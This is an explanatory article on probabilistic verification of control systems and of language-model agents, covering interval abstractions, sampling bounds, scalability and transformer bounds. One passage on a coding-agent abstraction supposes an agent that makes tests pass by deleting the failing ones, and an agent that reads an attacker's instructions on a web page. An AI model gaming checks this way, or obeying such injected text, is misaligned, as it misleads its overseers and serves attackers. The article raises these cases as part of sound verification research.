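The boxes account for the uncertain mass without assigning it a probability. In the drone experiment, Badings and colleagues compared a controller designed this way for the whole range of masses with one designed for a mass of exactly 1 kg. In simulations with a true mass of 0.75 kg, the 1 kg controller fell short of its guaranteed success probability from 6% of the starting states. The controller designed for the whole range met its guarantee from all of them.

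### One interval, then ten thousand

Suppose a tester starts a system 1,000 times from the same state, with the same action, and the system lands in a neighboring cell 150 times. The boxes are then single points, and both counts are 150. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is a common way to bound the probability of landing in that cell. At 95% confidence, its lower limit is the probability at which 150 or more landings would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the probability at which 150 or fewer would have that chance. This interval runs from 0.128 to 0.174, while the formulas of Badings and colleagues, with $\beta=0.025$, give a wider interval, from 0.108 to 0.193.

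An abstraction may need 10,000 such intervals, and its bound is guaranteed only if all of them are right. At 95% confidence each, up to 500 could be wrong on average. The usual remedy relies on the *union bound*, the fact that the chance of at least one interval being wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. To be 95% confident in the whole model, one therefore divides the permitted 5% by 10,000, which allows each interval at most a 0.0005% chance of being wrong.

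| Confidence in one interval | Clopper–Pearson limits | Limits from Badings and colleagues | Guaranteed confidence in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.128 to 0.174 | 0.108 to 0.193 | none |
| 99.9995% | 0.103 to 0.207 | 0.092 to 0.230 | 95% |

The union bound holds however the errors depend on one another. It makes the Clopper–Pearson interval only a little over twice as wide, and using about 5,400 samples instead of 1,000 would restore the original width.

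Transitions that never occur in the data are more troublesome. If none of the 1,000 runs ends in failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is still 0.013 at the stricter confidence. If this is true of every cell, the model allows a failure probability of 0.72 over 100 steps. Proving a low failure rate requires either far more samples or knowledge of the dynamics that rules out moving directly from most cells to failure.

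A lower bound of zero also matters for requirements without a time limit. A drone that returns to its charger with a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 at each step is certain to return eventually, but if the interval runs from 0 to 0.1, the drone may never return. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) call a model *stable* if every interval either excludes zero or consists only of zero. They show that checking complex long-run requirements on stable models needs only the kind of automaton used for ordinary MDPs, while other models need more restrictive automata, like those used for games. Their program handled stable models with up to 14.9 million transitions. They report that abstractions of known linear systems can be made stable with enough samples, but that abstractions of unknown nonlinear systems may contain intervals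 that include zero.

### When the equations are missing too

The boxes around each noise sample came from the system's equations. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, replace these equations with a single number, the *Lipschitz constant* $L$. If two states are a distance $d$ apart and meet the same action and the same noise, their next states are at most $Ld$ apart. A recorded step from $x$ to $x^+$ therefore says something about every other state in the same cell $c$. Under the same noise, each would have landed within

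$$L\cdot\max_{\hat x\in c}\|x-\hat x\|$$

of $x^+$. (If the recorded input differs from the one the controller will use, a similar term covers the difference.)

Suppose $L=1$ and the cell runs from 0 to 1. A recorded step starts at 0.4 and lands at 4.3. The farthest point in the cell is 0.6 away, so under the same noise every point in the cell lands between 3.7 and 4.9. This range overlaps both the cell from 3 to 4 and the cell from 4 to 5. If the starting cell runs only from 0.25 to 0.5, the range shrinks to 4.15 to 4.45, which is wholly inside the cell from 4 to 5.

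The program then counts as before. If 120 of 1,000 ranges lie inside the target and 190 touch it, the 95% limits are about 0.10 and 0.22. With unlimited data, they would approach 0.12 and 0.19. Only smaller cells or a smaller valid $L$ can narrow the interval further.

Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million recorded steps to steer a simulated car through a small maze. Their abstraction had 144 cells, each divided into nine sub-cells, and 8,199 transitions, and it took 72 minutes to build. Without the sub-cells, the bounds were vacuous. The system had only two state variables, but it had 121 possible inputs, so the 200 million steps provided about 1,275 samples for each combination of sub-cell and input. More state variables would multiply the number of combinations, and *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) is part of the work on building such models in parts.

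Nazeri and colleagues gave each interval a confidence of $1-0.05/10{,}000$ and concluded that the whole model was correct with probability at least 0.95, because it had fewer than 10,000 transitions. That count looks too low. Each transition's interval combines nine others, one per sub-cell, and all nine must be correct. The program also chooses the input for each sub-cell by comparing intervals computed from the same data, which favors inputs whose intervals happen to be too optimistic. A safe count includes every interval the program might have chosen, up to about 23 million. The flaw is easy to repair, because dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among that many intervals would make each only about 30% wider.

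The Lipschitz constant is harder to check. If the assumed value is too small, the ranges are too small, and the bound can be wrong without any sign of it in the results. The steepest change in the data is not a safe substitute, because a steeper one may lie between the samples. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, lists known Lipschitz constants as a common requirement of these methods. It describes a 2024 technique that estimates upper bounds on them, but those bounds are guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data.

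These methods design a controller rather than check an existing one. A trained network that switches abruptly between actions makes the combined system discontinuous, so that system has no finite Lipschitz constant. One way to avoid this problem is to sample each action separately and use a network verifier to find which actions are possible in each cell, as Katz and colleagues did for aircraft.

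### Replacing a camera with its error rates

Often the equations of motion are good enough, but perception is hard to model. No formula describes every image a car's camera might record, so the abstraction replaces the camera and its neural network with a table of error rates.

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study a car that brakes when a detector reports an obstacle. They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the chance of detection in each, and use the union bound to limit the chance that any of the intervals is wrong. But each interval covers only the *average* chance of detection within its bin. In their synthetic test, the detector detects the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 meters and 0.38 at 40 meters. With enough data, the interval for a bin from 30 to 40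 meters would shrink to a narrow band around 0.5 and exclude both of these probabilities.

They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the detections, measure how much it changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends. In the synthetic test, with the car starting at 50 meters and 20 meters per second, the resulting range of safety probabilities contained the simulated rate for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much as the true detection probability does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests, but they have not proved it.

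Peper and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, applied error rates to a standard control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from a noisy image, and another uses the estimate and the true speed to choose the throttle. They divided position and speed into 1,008 tiles and recorded 100 position estimates with the car in each tile. They then sorted the errors into 11 bins and computed an interval for each bin. The model had about 23,000 transitions and took five minutes to build.

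The reported probability that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps is at least 0.9991 from two starting points. Both are easy, since the car is already at or near top speed and only a few steps from the goal. The confidence level chosen for the intervals also doesn't hold for the whole model, because the published algorithm divides the permitted chance of error among the 11 error bins but not among the 1,008 tiles. If that chance is set at 5%, about 50 tiles could have a wrong interval on average. If all 100 estimates in a tile fall into one bin, the algorithm's lower limit for that bin is 0.94. Making the confidence level hold for all tiles at once would lower that limit to 0.88.

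The algorithm also computes intervals only for errors that occurred in the data, although an error that never occurred in 100 trials could still have a probability of almost 0.06. It tests the controller and the dynamics only at the corners of each tile, so it can miss what happens inside. The model covered every simulated run that Peper and colleagues compared it with, which is encouraging, but 0.9991 is closer to an estimate than to a bound with a known confidence.

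### Independent samples from the same conditions

All the sampled intervals above assume that the samples are independent. A simulator can supply independent samples by starting each run with new random noise, but recordings of a real machine are often not independent. Suppose someone collects the 1,000 runs from the earlier example over 20 days, with 50 runs a day, and the wind stays the same throughout each day. On three days, the wind pushes every run into the neighboring cell. The count is again 150, but there are only 20 independent observations, so the 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.38 instead of 0.128 to 0.174.

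The finished model makes a similar assumption about operation, which can be wrong for the same reason as in the earlier hidden-coin example. A detector that always misses certain dark vehicles will produce long runs of misses far more often than you would expect from its average error rate. The state must include whatever makes the errors persist, such as the wind or the color of the vehicle. Otherwise the model's intervals must be wide enough to cover every value that factor could take.

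The agent must also operate under conditions similar to those in which the samples were taken, and the same is true for models learned from the logs of language-model agents. Suppose the true transition probability in the example was 0.15 during sampling and has since risen to 0.20. The stricter interval, 0.103 to 0.207, happens to include the new value, but with a million samples it would have run from about 0.148 to 0.152 and missed it. More data from the old conditions narrow the interval, so a smaller change can make it wrong. Widening every interval by 0.05 at each end makes the model sound again if no probability has changed by more than 0.05, but data from the old conditions cannot establish that limit.

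Peper and colleagues measured the effect of a shift in a simpler task, in which an agent moves towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. Under the original conditions, the lower bound on the chance of success was 0.58, and every simulated run succeeded. When they added a constant offset of 2.45 units to the position estimates, the success rate fell to 0.505, below the bound. With an offset of 3 units, it fell to 0.025.

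*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) prepares for such changes by building a separate error model for each environmental condition. This helps only with conditions for which someone has collected data. Peper and colleagues instead collect new data before deployment and compute, for each tile, the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old intervals. The median probability over all tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four datasets from the original conditions, and 0 in all ten datasets from shifted conditions. But the median can stay high when the error rates have changed in almost half of the tiles, and those may be the dangerous ones. The test also left out offsets between 0 and 2.45, because the simulations were inconclusive about whether these broke the bound, so it doesn't show how well the check detects a moderate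 shift.

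## How large a system can these methods handle?

An industrial robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. None of the grids described so far covered a continuous space with more than five variables. The computation an abstraction requires grows with the number of state variables, because there are more cells, and with the size of the network, because each cell takes more work. It also grows with the number of steps, because small errors accumulate, and with the precision needed, because narrower intervals usually require smaller cells and therefore more of them.

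### What a state variable costs

Cutting each of $n$ state variables into $\kappa$ pieces gives a grid of $\kappa^n$ cells. With 100 pieces per variable, the grid has 10,000 cells in two dimensions, a million in three and a trillion in six.

An interval model also needs a lower and an upper limit for every pair of cells and every action. With $|A|$ actions, the full table holds $2\kappa^{2n}|A|$ numbers. With one action and eight bytes per number, the table takes up 1.6 gigabytes in two dimensions and 16 terabytes in three. Programs save much of this space by storing only the transitions that can occur, but they save less if the noise can carry the system from one cell to many others.

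### The network, the horizon and the intervals

The size of the network affects the work per cell, not the number of cells. Exact solvers can become very slow as networks grow, as they did in the block-stacking tests of Vinzent and colleagues. Linear relaxations like those of Adams and colleagues take far less computation, but their looser bounds on the outputs lead to wider intervals.

Computing time grows linearly with the horizon, because value iteration makes one pass over the model per step. The loss of precision over a longer horizon is usually the bigger problem. If the abstraction overstates the chance of failure by 0.01 at every step, then by the earlier formula for accumulated mismatch, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, the computed failure probability for a controller that never fails is 0.096 over 10 steps and 0.63 over 100.

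Running ten times as many steps with the same total error requires the error per step to be ten times smaller. If the error per step shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells, each variable's range must be divided into ten times as many intervals. That multiplies the number of cells by 100 in two dimensions and by a million in six.

The error does not always build up like this. Later steps add little error if most runs soon reach the goal or fail. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2025) gives a car-parking example in which the average gap between the upper and lower bounds first grew with the horizon and then shrank.

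Removing the step limit can make the guarantee worthless. A finite sample never rules out a transition, so a model built only from samples must allow a small chance that any cell leads straight to failure. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* proves that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is then 0 for every controller, however much data there is. A hard bound on the size of the noise can remove this problem.

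### Faster hardware

Value iteration treats every cell separately within a step, so it suits graphics processors, which carry out thousands of small calculations at once. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) also splits up the work within each cell. The spare probability is handed out in order of danger, so each successor's share depends on how much the earlier ones took. Those amounts are running totals of the interval widths, and a graphics processor can compute all the running totals of $n$ numbers in about $\log_2 n$ rounds. It can then work out every share at the same time.

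They compared their package with the two other tools they knew of, on 35 models and a horizon of 200 steps. The largest model had tens of millions of transitions. On a desktop computer with a graphics card with 6 GB of memory, the times for that model were:

| Tool | Processor | Time |
|---|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | ordinary | 6,865 s |
| PRISM | ordinary | 1,235 s |
| IntervalMDP.jl | ordinary | 372 s |
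| IntervalMDP.jl | graphics | 30 s |

The graphics version is 41 times faster than PRISM. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the full transition table by 16 in two dimensions and by 64 in three, so this speed-up pays for one halving in two dimensions and for none in three. Graphics cards also tend to have less memory than the computers they sit in, and memory often runs out before time does. (The graphics version rounds its numbers by default, while the soundness theorem assumes exact arithmetic. The package can also calculate with exact fractions.)

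Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a tool called Tessa in *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains*. Tessa stores the current probability of each state and runs a short program that updates all of these probabilities by one step, so it doesn't need to store the full transition matrix. For 12 variables with three values each, it stores about 530,000 probabilities, whereas the full matrix would have 280 billion entries. Running on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, Tessa was over 100 times faster than the next fastest tool on three families of test problems, measured on the hardest instance that any other tool could solve.

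The time still grew exponentially with the number of variables. If each additional two-valued variable doubles the work, a hundredfold speed-up makes room for six or seven more variables in the same time. Tessa also needs exact probabilities, because it computes the distribution forwards from the start. In an interval model, the worst choice of probabilities in a cell depends on how dangerous the cell's successors are, and a program computes that danger by working backwards from the last step.

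### Storing each axis separately

Suppose a robot moves across a floor divided into 100 columns and 100 rows, and the random disturbances in the two directions are independent. From any state, the chance of landing in a cell is then the chance of landing in its column times the chance of landing in its row. A *factored* model stores one probability interval for each column and each row, so it needs 200 intervals for each starting cell and action instead of 10,000.

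In general, the factored table holds $2n\kappa^{n+1}|A|$ numbers instead of $2\kappa^{2n}|A|$, so it is smaller by a factor of $\kappa^{n-1}/n$. With 100 pieces per variable, that is a factor of 50 in two dimensions and about 1.7 billion in six. But a six-dimensional grid this fine has a trillion starting cells, and its factored table would take almost 10 petabytes per action.

Mathiesen and colleagues therefore used a much coarser grid for the seven-dimensional system they solved in 2025, with only eight cells per axis and about 2.1 million in total. The factored model took up 2.3 GB, compared with a calculated 70 TB for the full table. Building it took about a minute, and computing the bounds over ten steps took nearly four hours on 12 processor cores. Going from six dimensions to seven multiplied the number of cells by 8 and the time for the bounds by 39. Factoring mainly saves memory,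 but the computing time still grows roughly with the square of the number of cells.

The number of dimensions is a poor guide to what the method can prove. For the seven-dimensional system, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe averaged 0.952 over the starting cells and the upper bound averaged about 1, so the gap of 0.048 may be entirely due to imprecision. That system was linear and had no controller to check. In the same study, a cart and pole had only four state variables, but its equation of motion was a neural network, and its lower bound averaged 0.004 even with a grid of 192,000 cells.

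Precise bounds still require a lot of memory, even with factored storage. In the two-dimensional car-parking problem, increasing the grid from 50 to 600 cells per axis reduced the average gap between the bounds after 100 steps from 0.020 to 0.0014, but increased memory use from 36 MB to 59 GB.

### What factoring does to the bound

Factoring can tighten a bound because it rules out some distributions that separate intervals for each cell would allow. Suppose a robot moves right with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise left. Independently, it moves up with probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise down. The upper-right and lower-left cells are unsafe.

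Multiplying the limits gives each of the four cells a probability interval from 0.16 to 0.36. The two safe cells must have a combined probability of at least 0.32, so a model with these intervals allows a failure probability of up to 0.68. But the true failure probability can't exceed 0.52, which occurs when the probabilities of moving right and moving up are both 0.6 or both 0.4.

Finding this exact worst case means optimizing a product of unknown probabilities, and Mathiesen and colleagues describe doing so efficiently as an open problem. Their program handles one axis at a time. If the robot moves right, the program uses the worst probability of moving up, which is 0.6. If the robot moves left, the program uses the worst probability of moving down, also 0.6. The result is 0.60, between the exact answer and the one from separate intervals. It is too high because the program allows the vertical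 probabilities to depend on the horizontal outcome, and in the real system they do not. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that this shortcut is sound and never gives a looser bound than multiplying the intervals.

The disturbances must be independent, however. Suppose one gust of wind pushes the robot either right and up or left and down, with probability 0.5 each. The chance of moving right is 0.5 and so is the chance of moving up, so a factored model multiplies them and gives a probability of 0.25 for reaching the upper-right cell, when the true probability is 0.5. Wider intervals don't restore soundness, because no two independent moves can produce this pattern. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* proves more generally that no factored set of distributions can soundly represent a system whose transition probabilities on the grid do not factor.

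These methods can handle some dependence between disturbances. If the disturbances are independent within each of a few conditions, such as gusts from the left or from the right, a program can build one factored model per condition and bound each condition's probability. Mathiesen and colleagues do this for mixtures of Gaussian distributions.

### Factored models from data

A factored model also has fewer intervals to estimate, so each can have a larger share of the permitted chance of error. The resulting reduction in samples is modest because the number needed depends only on the logarithm of that share. For a robot with four state variables, 30 cells per axis and nine actions, the formula in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* gives about a quarter fewer samples for intervals of the same width.

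The test of this robot ran on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. The factored model had 810,000 cells and took up 3.4 GB, while an ordinary interval model would have needed 80 GB and did not fit. With 1,000 samples for each cell and action, the robot's probability of reaching its goal is at least 0.50, with 95% confidence. With 25,000 samples, the bound rises to 0.87 at the same confidence, but this takes about 180 billion simulated steps, far more than anyone could collect from a physical robot. Factoring doesn't remove the need to sample every cell and action.

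The improvement over ordinary interval models was largest when data were scarce. For a steered vehicle with three state variables, the guaranteed probability of success rose from 0.0009 to 0.27 with 1,000 samples per cell and action, but only from 0.86 to 0.92 with 25,000.

### When smaller cells lead to the right answer

Gracia and Lahijanian show that, even with unlimited memory, the model's representation of uncertainty determines whether the bounds converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. They define a model's *ambiguity* as the largest Wasserstein distance between any two next-state distributions that it allows for the same cell and action.

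They prove that if the ambiguity goes to zero as the cells shrink, the lower and upper bounds both converge to the highest probability any controller can achieve. A program that keeps refining the grid will then bring the bounds within any chosen distance of each other in finitely many rounds. The theorem covers tasks with a step limit on known systems with bounded disturbances. The next state must also have a bounded probability density and vary smoothly enough with the current state. A fixed network that switches abruptly between actions violates the smoothness condition, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

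Building two models from the same calculation shows whether the ambiguity vanishes. The calculation divides the possible disturbances into small pieces of known probability and finds the region reachable from a given cell under each piece. A set-valued model assigns each piece's whole probability to its region and leaves open only how that probability is divided among the cells inside. As the cells and pieces shrink, the regions shrink too, and the ambiguity disappears.

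An interval model instead computes separate limits for each target cell. The lower limit adds up the pieces whose regions lie wholly inside the target, and the upper limit adds up those whose regions touch it. If the system pulls nearby states apart, the region reached from a cell can be wider than the cell itself, however small the cells are. The region then never fits inside one target, so the lower limits stay at zero. If each region touches three cells, the upper limits are about three times the true probabilities. The model can therefore allow a probability of 1 for entering an unsafe area when the true probability is 1/3, even after the cells are halved.

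A test on a temperature controller with one state variable and 20 steps was consistent with this. After eight rounds of refinement, the set-valued model's bounds were within 0.02 of each other, while the interval model's bounds had not improved. This weakness arises when the intervals are built from reachable regions. For some simpler systems, such as certain linear ones, researchers can compute the tightest possible interval for each transition, and the resulting interval models converge.

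The convergence theorem guarantees that a finite number of cells is enough, but it gives no rate from which to estimate that number. In the temperature test, the eighth round used 1,280 cells and 256 pieces of disturbance for a single variable. The same resolution in six dimensions would take about $4\times10^{18}$ cells.

### The controller studies side by side

The table lists results for systems with neural network controllers, then two results for systems without them. Where a study reported a probability of success, the table gives the corresponding limit on the probability of failure.

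| Study and task | Controller network | State variables | Steps | Upper bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker (2020), pendulum | 3 layers of 64 | 2 | 7 | 0 in part of the starting region | 50 min |
| Bacci and Parker (2022), pendulum | 2 layers of 32 or 64 | 2 | 6 | 0.057 | 70 min |
| Katz and colleagues, aircraft | 9 networks, 5 layers of 25 | 4, plus the last advisory | 40 | 0.0605 | 10 days |
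| Vinzent and colleagues (2026), 4 blocks | 2 layers of 64 | whole numbers | no limit | 0.19 | 2.1 h |
| Vinzent and colleagues (2026), 6 blocks | 2 layers of 32 | whole numbers | no limit | 0.30 | 4.0 h |
| Mathiesen and colleagues, linear system | none | 7 | 10 | 0.048 on average | 3.9 h |
| *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions*, robot | none | 4 | none stated | 0.13, with 95% confidence | 2.3 h to build |

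These bounds can't be used to rank the methods. The bound of 0.19 for four blocks is close to the true value, because Vinzent and colleagues also proved that this policy can fail with a probability of at least 0.17. The 0.0605 for aircraft assumes the worst starting point and pilots who often respond wrongly, while the 0.048 for the linear system is an average over starting cells, some of which may be much worse. The robot's result depends on sampled data, and its method designs a controller instead of checking a given one. The running times were also measured on different computers.

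Even so, none of the controllers in the table has more than a few hundred hidden units per network, and none of those with continuous states has more than four state variables apart from the last advisory. The seven-dimensional result involves no network, so it doesn't extend that range. Adams and colleagues handled five state variables and networks with 500 hidden units, but those networks predicted the system's motion and did not control it.

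### Doing without the grid

Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could be in. A box in 14 dimensions takes only 28 numbers to describe, so this can work for systems whose grids would not fit in memory. The method suits disturbances with firm limits. Gaussian noise has no limits, so every state is possible after a single step. The analysis shows only whether failure is possible, not how likely it is. Bacci and Parker's moving regions are a form of reachability analysis that includes probabilities.

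The certificates described earlier need no transition table or step limit. However, Mathiesen and colleagues note that certificates of this kind, which they call stochastic barrier functions, tend to give looser bounds than abstractions. Checking a neural certificate can also still require a grid, as it did for Badings and colleagues.

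## Can a language-model agent be described by a finite set of states?

A language-model agent takes text as input instead of a few numbers. A program calls a language model, carries out the action the model outputs (such as a web search or a shell command), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's *context window* limits how many it can process at once. The number of possible inputs is therefore finite, even without using a grid to group them.

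### A finite chain with too many states

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes a language model using a finite set of states. Each state is a *context*, the text in the model's window. The model assigns a probability to every token, and the program running it draws one and adds it to the end of the context. If the window was already full, the oldest token is dropped. The probability of each next context depends only on the current one, so a model generating text without outside input is a Markov chain. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, the chain has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states.

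The paper proves that this chain has a single stationary distribution: whatever the starting text, the model spends the same long-run share of its time in each context. A softmax gives every token some probability, so the model can get from any context to any full window of text by writing it out token by token. For safety questions this has an awkward consequence. A model that writes forever will, with probability 1, eventually produce every possible window of text, including every harmful one. Without a limit on the number of steps, the failure probability is 1 for a well-trained model and an untrained one alike. (Many programs never draw very unlikely tokens, and then the argument no longer applies.)

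The paper also bounds the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the language it learned from. With high probability, the average distance is at most the average on the training data plus a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Because this bounds only an average over contexts, it can't give an interval that holds for every context.

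The number of states makes the chain useless for direct computation. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a window of $K$ allow $V+V^2+\dots+V^K$ contexts, and nearly all of them have the full length. With 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, that is about

$$100{,}000^{1{,}000{,}000}=10^{5{,}000{,}000}.$$

A grid with 100 pieces per variable would reach this size at 2.5 million variables, and the largest grid described above had seven.

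Watching the agent also isn't enough to estimate the transition probabilities, because the context only gets longer until the window is full, so a run never visits the same context twice before then. Exact bisimulation would merge few of these contexts, as with other softmax policies, so a usable finite model has to group contexts that are merely similar.

### What tools and memory add

The chain over contexts also leaves out the agent's environment. The result of a shell command depends on the files on disk, so the state has to include them. An agent that saves notes to a file and rereads them later has memory outside its context window.

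In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) classify agents by the memory that the surrounding software lets them keep between steps. They describe an agent's behavior by its *traces*, which are sequences of inputs and the actions the agent took in response, and ask which traces have a nonzero chance of occurring. Their example is an agent that must book a flight to London for under $500.

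| Memory | Booking agent | Set of possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Fills in fixed slots for destination, date and budget | Regular |
| A stack | Suspends the booking to check a calendar, then returns to it | Context-free |
| Unlimited reading and writing | Collects notes and files of any length and rereads them at will | Recursively enumerable |

A set of traces is *regular* if a machine with finitely many states can recognize its members by reading each one from left to right. If an agent's traces form a regular set, then whether the agent can reach an unsafe state is decidable, meaning that some program always finds the answer. If the transition probabilities are also known, a probabilistic model checker can compute the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state.

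An agent with strict call and return can interrupt a task for a subtask, and nest subtasks to any depth. A machine that recognizes its traces then needs a stack, a pile of records from which it can read only the top one, and the set of traces is *context-free*. An algorithm can still decide whether the agent can reach an unsafe state, and standard methods can analyze the probability that it does if all the transition probabilities are known. If the tools may also behave in ways that have no known probabilities, no general procedure can compute the worst-case probability. No algorithm can decide in general whether two such agents have exactly the same possible traces, although this is decidable for agents with bounded memory.

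If an agent can read and write without limit, it can carry out any computation. Its possible traces are *recursively enumerable*, meaning that a program can list them one after another, but no program can always recognize an impossible trace. No program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever call the payment tool, because that would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Agents that work with files and databases are usually of this kind, unless something limits their storage.

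In practice, a step limit or a storage quota always makes a language-model agent's system finite, so questions about its behavior become decidable. But a one-gigabyte disk can hold about $10^{2.4\text{ billion}}$ different contents, so a decidable question may still be infeasible to compute. Combining agents multiplies the number of states, and ten agents with 20 control states each have about ten trillion joint states. Koohestani and colleagues show that agents with bounded memory can together carry out any computation if they share an unlimited store. They advise developers to give an agent the weakest kind of memory that its task allows.

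The classification describes the software around the model more than the model itself, because it assumes that the model gives every permitted action some probability. The set of possible traces therefore depends only on what the software permits. That can be enough to prove that the agent never books a flight without passing through a confirmation step, but it does not show how likely the model is to book the wrong flight.

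Koohestani and colleagues also state a theorem that an agent with bounded memory gives a finite Markov chain, or an MDP if the surroundings involve unknown choices. As written, the theorem's condition is too weak. It requires merged situations to allow the same moves, but a Markov chain also needs each move to have the same probability in all of them, as in a bisimulation. Suppose the agent may book in two merged situations, and does so with probability 0.9 in one and 0.01 in the other. The condition holds, but no single probability of booking describes the merged state.

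A language-model agent can easily have more states than its software defines, because the prompt is also a form of memory, as Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge. If the software has five control states but puts the whole conversation into the prompt, the agent has more than five states. Two customers may have filled in the same slots, but if one wrote "I'm not sure yet" and the other wrote "go ahead", the model may treat them differently.

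### One label, many histories

Suppose an abstraction of a coding agent has the state "tests passed, not yet committed". In one history that leads to this state, the user asked the agent to commit its changes as soon as the tests passed, and the model commits next with probability 0.98. In another, the user asked to see the changes first, and the probability is 0.03. A sound interval for the probability of committing from this state has to contain both values. It also has to cover histories in which the agent made the tests pass by deleting the ones that failed, or read a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Without a way to bound the model's behavior over all the histories that lead to this state, the only interval guaranteed to be sound runs from 0 to 1.

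The same difficulty affects any small model of an agent that reads its full history, including the machines with 7 to 43 states that *Automata from Agent Traces* fits to agent logs.

Refinement could split the state, for instance by recording whether the user asked to review the changes. Witness splitting did this automatically for the block-stacking policies of Vinzent and colleagues, but it only had to compare the values of a few whole-number variables. To do the same here, a solver would have to search through all the histories that fit the label to find one in which the model commits. It would then need to find a condition on text that separates this history from the others, and trace that condition back through the earlier steps.

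A controller that reads a gap and a closing speed is much easier to bound than a language-model agent, because its outputs vary little within a small enough cell of inputs. Text has no comparable measure of distance. "Do now commit" and "do not commit" have opposite meanings but differ by one letter, while two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common.

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so each text becomes a point in a numeric space. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, each list has 768 entries, so a text of 1,000 tokens becomes 768,000 numbers. The network's output varies continuously with these numbers, but almost all points in the space correspond to no text, and neighboring texts are far apart compared with the regions that current methods can handle.

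### What bounds on transformers can cover

Language models are usually *transformers*, networks built around an operation called *attention*. An attention *head* computes three vectors for each token, called the query, key and value. To produce its output for a token, the head scores every token it has access to by taking the dot product of the current token's query and the other token's key. It then turns the scores into weights with a softmax and outputs the weighted average of the values.

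The layers of a ReLU controller multiply uncertain inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key are both uncertain, and the product of two uncertain numbers is harder to enclose. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $qk\le q$ and $qk\le k$. At $q=1$ and $k=0$, the first bound gives 1 and the second gives 0, the true value. An earlier method always used the same one of the two. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them by writing the smaller one as

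$$\min(q,k)=q-\max(0,\,q-k).$$

The last term is a ReLU, so established methods for bounding ReLU networks apply to it. This approach gave tighter bounds in most cases on 1,400 verification tasks for ten small models that classify the sentiment of sentences. Each task allowed small changes to the vectors of a few chosen words. Liu and colleagues say the verification of transformers is still "at a very early stage".

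Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the exact worst case of a single attention head is NP-hard even with two tokens, if the query can vary and the tokens range over boxes. Once the scores can move by a constant amount, even a good approximation is hard to compute.

The problem becomes easy if each position has a list of permitted tokens, which is also closer to how text really varies. Fix the query, and let $w_j>0$ be the exponential of token $j$'s score and $h_j$ the quantity of interest in its value. The head's output exceeds a number $r$ exactly when

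$$\frac{\sum_j w_jh_j}{\sum_j w_j}>r,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad\sum_j w_j\,(h_j-r)>0.$$

Each term of the last sum depends on only one position, so a program can choose the worst token for each position separately. With 20 options at each of ten positions, it makes 200 evaluations for each trial value of $r$ instead of checking $20^{10}$ combinations. If the query also has a list of options, the program repeats this for each of them. But the result covers only one head, and the positions are independent only in the first layer, because in later layers every vector mixes information from several tokens.

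The softmax itself causes less trouble if separate limits on the scores are all that is known. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, find the lowest possible weighted average by sorting the tokens by value. The lowest-valued tokens get their highest scores and the others get their lowest, and the program tries every cut-off between the two groups. One of these results is the exact minimum. (Bacci and Parker's limits on action probabilities are the special case in which one action has the value 1 and the others 0.)

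Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that the bound is the best one obtainable from separate score limits alone, but it weakens quickly as the text gets longer. In a test on artificial attention problems, it certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none of 600 with 32. Better bounds must account for how the scores depend on each other and on the values. Ataei's method does this for one attention head at a time. On every head of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those from CROWN, the standard method based on linear bounds, usually by a factor of four to twenty.

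Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, bounded the output of the whole of GPT-2 small. They let every number in the input vectors move by up to 0.002 and asked whether the most likely next token could change. For 45 of 50 inputs, none of the other 19 leading candidates could overtake it. When they included the rest of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, they could certify only 20 inputs.

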